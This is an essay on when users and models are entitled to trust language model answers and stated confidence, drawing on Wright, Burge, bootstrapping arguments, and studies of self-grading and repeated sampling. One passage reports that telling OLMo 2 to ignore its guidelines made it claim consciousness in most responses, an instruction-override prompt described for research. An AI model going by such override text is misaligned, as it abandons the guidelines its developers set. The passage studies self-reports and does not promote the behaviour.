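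A language model is far more accurate than dice, but it fails the same condition. Someone who asks it for Australia's capital presupposes that it is good at answering such questions. They could check this with an atlas, which is more secure than the model. Wright's conditions therefore entitle the user to trust their eyes while reading the atlas, but not to assume without checking that the model is reliable.

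The model itself is in a different position because, without a search engine or other tools, it can check an answer only by running the same network again. The second condition may therefore hold. Whether the first holds is less clear, because a model's training texts include many reports of language models inventing facts. If a model can have reasons at all, these reports give it a reason to doubt some of its answers, such as those about strangers' birthdays.

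Wright also describes a right to act on a claim without trusting it. A starving Robinson Crusoe finds some strange fruit. He has no evidence that it is edible, but he will die if he doesn't eat, so eating it can't leave him worse off. A hiker with a snakebite, no phone signal and only a small model stored on the phone might be in the same position, if following the model's advice can't do more harm than doing nothing. The hiker may then follow the advice but has no right to believe it. Wright points out that nobody can rationally form beliefs from a source while undecided about whether it works.

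### Relying on a source without proof that it works

Graham and Pedersen explain that, for Burge, a belief has warrant if it comes from the normal working of a competence that is reliable in normal conditions. He originally called the warrant a justification if it involves reasons that the person can bring to mind, and an entitlement if it doesn't. A small child who sees a brown ball is entitled to believe that a ball is there, although the child can't argue that eyesight is reliable and may not have the concept of reliability. Burge thinks that requiring reasons would make perceptual knowledge too intellectual, since animals and small children would then have none.

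On Wright's account, people whose eyes are failing can still be entitled to trust them, as long as they have no reason to suspect a problem. On Burge's account, entitlement depends on whether the competence that forms the belief is reliable. His account suits a language model better in this respect, because it doesn't require the model to give reasons or prove its own reliability. A model that has beliefs and forms them by a reliable competence could be entitled to them.

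The account is hard to apply to a model for two reasons. Burge ties warrant to the function of belief, which he takes to be truth, but a language model's initial training rewards predicting text, whether or not the text is true. It is also unclear what normal conditions are for a model. Its competence may be reliable if they are questions about national capitals, but may not be if they include the capitals of obscure provinces.

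Burge extended entitlement to the word of others in "Content Preservation" (1993). Roughly, people may accept a claim that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), he turned to machines. Some mathematical proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, include computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand. Burge argued that a mathematician may be entitled to rely on such a result without first gathering evidence about how well the computer works.

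The default right to accept what one reads lapses when there are stronger reasons for doubt, and users of chatbots usually have some. They may have seen a warning under the text box, read about invented court cases or caught the model in a mistake. Any of these gives the user a reason to find out how often the model makes mistakes on questions like this one, though none of them shows that "Canberra" is wrong. If the model has a good record, the user can rely on that record and no longer needs the default right.

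Burge's reason for the default right also applies less well to language models. He holds that intelligible speech is normally a sign of a rational source, and that such sources generally aim at the truth. A language model writes intelligible text whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, all of them intelligible dates.

### Does the risk spread upwards?

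Suppose you merely trust that there is a material world, and your belief that there is a hand in front of you depends on that trust. Then you may seem to be merely trusting that there is a hand, too. Wright calls this the leaching problem and compares it to damp rising through a building, and *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (Moretti and Wright, 2022) returns to it. Alspector-Kelly states the problem in terms of risk. If there is no material world, there is no hand, so any risk of being wrong about the world is also a risk of being wrong about the hand. An entitlement to trust that there is a material world doesn't reduce this risk, because it reflects only that you have to rely on the claim, not that the claim is likely to be true.

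Wright replies that the risk affects your belief that you have reliable evidence, not your belief that there is a hand. If your eyes are in fact giving you reliable evidence of a hand, your belief in the hand is well supported, and you can know that it is there. You are therefore entitled to claim that you know there is a hand, but you don't know that you know it.

If this reply works, it also separates a model's answer from its claim to know that answer. Suppose a user were entitled to trust a reliable model. The user could then learn from it that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But that entitlement alone would not enable either the user or the model to know that the model's "I know it" was true.

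The reply is less helpful to a user who needs a probability. Suppose a user is 90% confident that a model is good at geography, in which case it is right 99% of the time. If it isn't good at geography, it is right half the time. The user's confidence in an answer should then be

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.941$$

The doubt about the model has lowered the user's confidence in the answer from 99% to 94%. An entitlement might allow the user to ignore that doubt, but it wouldn't make a wrong answer less likely.

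Other philosophers have criticised Wright's reply. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* (2016) argues that the most stable version of his view has no answer to the strongest form of the problem. According to *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure*, both Wright and his critics are wrong to think that the problem essentially depends on closure. If so, rejecting closure wouldn't solve it.

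A second objection, the alchemy problem, is that entitlement seems to turn into evidence. What you see is evidence that there is a hand, and a hand implies a material world. If evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever follows from it, you now have evidence for the material world, although you started out only trusting that it exists. Wright replies that evidence doesn't always carry over to what follows, as the case of the disguised mule shows. He still accepts closure for warrant in general, which includes evidence and entitlement.

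*On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that Wright underestimates this problem. Alspector-Kelly adds that knowledge normally requires belief, so it is hard to see how someone could know a claim that they only trust. Even if alchemy is harmless when we trust that the material world exists, it would be a poor way to assess a language model, because a user could trust the model, accept its answers and then count those answers as evidence that the trust was justified.

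### A thousand coloured cards

The same reasoning looks worse when someone repeats it. In Alspector-Kelly's example, you look at 1,000 coloured cards, one at a time. The first looks red, so you believe it is red, and you note that it both looks red and is red. After doing the same for every card, you conclude that your colour vision was right all 1,000 times and is therefore reliable.

This exercise, which philosophers call bootstrapping, is worthless as a test because you never compared how a card looked with anything else. Yet each step seems fine. Only a sceptic would deny that you can learn a card's colour by looking, and 1,000 successes in a row would normally be excellent evidence of reliability.

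A model can do the same thing. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, then grades each answer by considering the question again. If it always reaches the same answer, it gives itself 1,000 out of 1,000, whether its accuracy is 50% or 99%. Bayes' theorem shows how much a user should learn from this score:

$$\frac{P(99\% \mid \text{score})}{P(50\% \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(99\%)}{P(50\%)} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid 99\%)}{P(\text{score} \mid 50\%)} = \frac{P(99\%)}{P(50\%)} \times \frac{1}{1}$$

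The perfect score was certain in either case, so the odds don't change.

Philosophers disagree about which step of the reasoning is at fault. Jonathan Vogel presented the problem in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism. In his example, Roxanne believes her car's fuel gauge with no idea whether it works. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge *is* reliable, reliabilism seems to imply that she knows all her premises and can therefore know her conclusion. Vogel later proposed a ban on such reasoning, so that nobody can justify the belief that a rule is reliable by using that rule.

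Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable, including the dogmatist view of perception. A theory can avoid the problem by holding that you can't learn anything from a source unless you know it is reliable. This seems to bring back the endless series of checks, but Cohen suggested that you may gain both kinds of knowledge together, once enough of your beliefs support one another.

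Others accept the inference. James Van Cleve thinks the alternative is scepticism, because people can't test all their sources without relying on at least one of them. Michael Bergmann thinks such circular reasoning can be harmless for someone who has no doubts about the source, but doesn't help someone who doubts it.

Users who ask whether a model is reliable already have doubts, so even Bergmann's view gives them no reason to accept the model's rating of itself. Alspector-Kelly notes that if you check whether an animal is a disguised mule by looking at it, you can predict the verdict before you look. The model's rating of itself is predictable in the same way, and a test is useful only if it could give a bad result.

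### What breaks the circle?

Real models don't accept all their own answers. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. If a grader with these rates checks answers of accuracy *a*, the share it accepts is

$$0.98a + 0.68(1-a) = 0.68 + 0.30a$$

The table compares this with three other tests. The last column assumes that two equally accurate sources answer four-option questions, that their mistakes are independent, and that their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

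| True accuracy | Score from an answer key | Self-grader that accepts everything | Self-grader with Gemma's rates | Agreement between two independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 83% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 92% | 65% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Gemma's score does rise with its accuracy, so a user who knew how often it accepts its right answers and its wrong ones could calculate the accuracy as (score − 0.68) / 0.30. But someone has to grade the model's answers against known ones to find those rates, and the rates may differ for other questions. Suppose a model is right half the time on a harder set, where it accepts 90% of its wrong answers instead of 68%. Its score would be 94%, and the formula would give an accuracy of 87% instead of 50%.

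Testing a model against known answers avoids circular reasoning because the answers don't come from the model, and a small number of questions can be enough to rule out a very poor model. A model with 99% accuracy gets 20 out of 20 questions right about 82% of the time, while a model with 50% accuracy does so about once in a million attempts. Mistakes in the answer key generally lower a good model's score.

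Two independent sources can reveal their accuracy even without a key. Under the assumptions in the table, the share of questions on which they agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{3}$$

If two sources agree on 65% of the questions, each must be right about 80% of the time. Among the answers they agree on, 98% are right, because they seldom make the same mistake by chance.

None of this holds if the sources share their mistakes. If a model is right 80% of the time and two copies of it always give the same answers, only 80% of the answers they agree on are right. Suppose two models have learned the same falsehood about 10% of the questions, make independent mistakes on the rest, and are each right 80% of the time overall. They agree on 81% of the questions, and 87% of those answers are right. A user who assumed that all their mistakes were independent would infer from the 81%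 agreement that each model is right 90% of the time.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some mistakes. When a model reviews its own reasoning in a new session, as in the study by Mei and colleagues, the two sessions have even more in common than two different models do. An atlas or a calculator is a better check, because its faults have different causes.

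### Asking the same model ten times

Users without a second source can ask one model the same question repeatedly and see whether its answers agree. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared this method with stated confidence. They put 270 questions to a version of DeepSeek R1 with 32 billion parameters, covering facts and mathematics. For each question they generated ten short answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls in group *k*, the entropy is

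$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups. The paper then tests how well low entropy predicts that the most common answer is right.

| Method | Average tokens generated | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated without reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| Confidence stated after about 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
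| Agreement among ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones far better than confidence stated without reasoning. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap, raising the AUROC of stated confidence on factual questions from 0.66 to 0.84, close to the 0.89 for agreement, although accuracy hardly changed. A separate model could predict similar confidences from the written reasoning alone.

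Podolak and Verma suggest that reliable stated confidence is largely a summary of the alternatives the model writes out while reasoning. Their results fit this explanation but don't establish their further conclusion that the model has no hidden signal of uncertainty to draw on. Stated confidence did better than chance on factual questions even without any reasoning. A model may also have information that its stated number leaves out, and probes suggest that Gemma does.

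Repeated answers to the same question can reveal some mistakes without an answer key. If a model answers "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times, at least four of those answers must be wrong. But agreement doesn't prove that any of them are right. Podolak and Verma illustrate their method with the question of where the computing pioneer Charles Babbage was born. The model answers "Cambridge" five times and "London" twice, so "Cambridge" wins, but Babbage was most likely born in London.

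Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't detect an error it makes every time. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to 700 of 1,000 questions, always gives the same wrong answer to another 100, and varies on the remaining 200. Of the 800 unanimous answers, 87.5% are right. Asking each question 1,000 times instead of ten wouldn't change this, because repetition can't distinguish the 100 consistent mistakes from the 700 consistent right answers.

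### Does the right extend to the model's word about its confidence?

A user who has graded enough of a model's geography answers can rely on its future ones, and is equally entitled to believe the model when it says "my answer is right". But those grades don't justify trusting an answer marked "90% sure" more than one marked "60% sure", because the user could have graded every answer without looking at the stated confidence. A colleague may know a lot of geography and still be a poor judge of when she is wrong. To rely on the percentages, the user has to check them separately.

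Stated confidence might seem to need more than a good record, since it appears to describe the model's own state. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for a model's statement about itself to be evidence for what it reports. The *reference condition* requires that the word "I" refer to the system that produces the statement. The *causation condition* requires that the reported state helped produce the statement. For example, when someone tells you that it is raining, the weather is normally part of why they say so. If they play you an old recording of the same sentence, you learn nothing about today's weather, even if it is raining.

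Šekrst applied these conditions to claims about consciousness in small open models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. When asked "Are you conscious?", the assistant version of one model, OLMo 2, denied it in 23 of 25 responses. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. The training texts help explain the denials. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in one early training collection of 383 billion tokens, but occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the sample dialogues that developers later used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the affirmations are evidence about consciousness, because nobody has shown that either depends on whether the model is conscious.

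This conclusion doesn't apply to stated confidence when it is treated as a forecast. In one common form of training, people choose the better of two responses. Šekrst points out that this can make a model reliable only about things those people can check, which include whether Canberra is the capital of Australia but not whether the model is conscious. Developers can therefore reward confidence that matches the facts, as training with the Brier score does, and users can test the result. If the model is well calibrated, a user can rely on its figures for similar questions without knowing what produces them. The reference condition matters little here, since the forecast is about the answer, not about whatever "I" refers to.

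The conclusion does apply to "I am 90% sure" when read as a literal report of the model's credence, because grading its answers can't confirm that it has such a credence.

Evidence from inside the network could help, but Šekrst sets a demanding standard for it. Researchers must identify the state a model reports by something other than its reports, then change that state while keeping the prompt the same and check whether the report changes. Some researchers have steered a model using the difference between its activations when it claims to be conscious and when it denies it. Šekrst objects that this shows only that the report depends on an earlier stage of the same report.

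The steering experiment on Gemma is open to the same objection, because its direction came from the model's *stated* confidence. Miao and Ungar's accuracy direction avoids this objection because it came from right and wrong answers. The evidence would be stronger if changing the activations along that direction changed the stated confidence accordingly. Šekrst thinks that models can sometimes meet this kind of standard. Jack Lindsey inserted a known concept into the activations of Anthropic's Opus models, and the models reported it about 20% of the time under favourable conditions.

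Šekrst also requires a self-report to stay the same when someone rewords the question, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite. That is too strict for stated confidence. If a user who grew up in Australia writes "Surely it's Sydney?", their opinion may be evidence, so a model could reasonably become less confident. But the model has no reason to change its confidence if the user only asks for a mark out of ten instead of a percentage.

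Chat software normally adds hidden markers to show whose turn it is to write, and these can matter too. Without them, OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 5% of its responses, down from 34%. Šekrst didn't test whether removing the markers also affects stated confidence, but Kim and Kang found that changing the preceding text could greatly alter a model's token probabilities. A developer who has tested a model's stated confidence inside a chat program should therefore test it again before using the model outside one.
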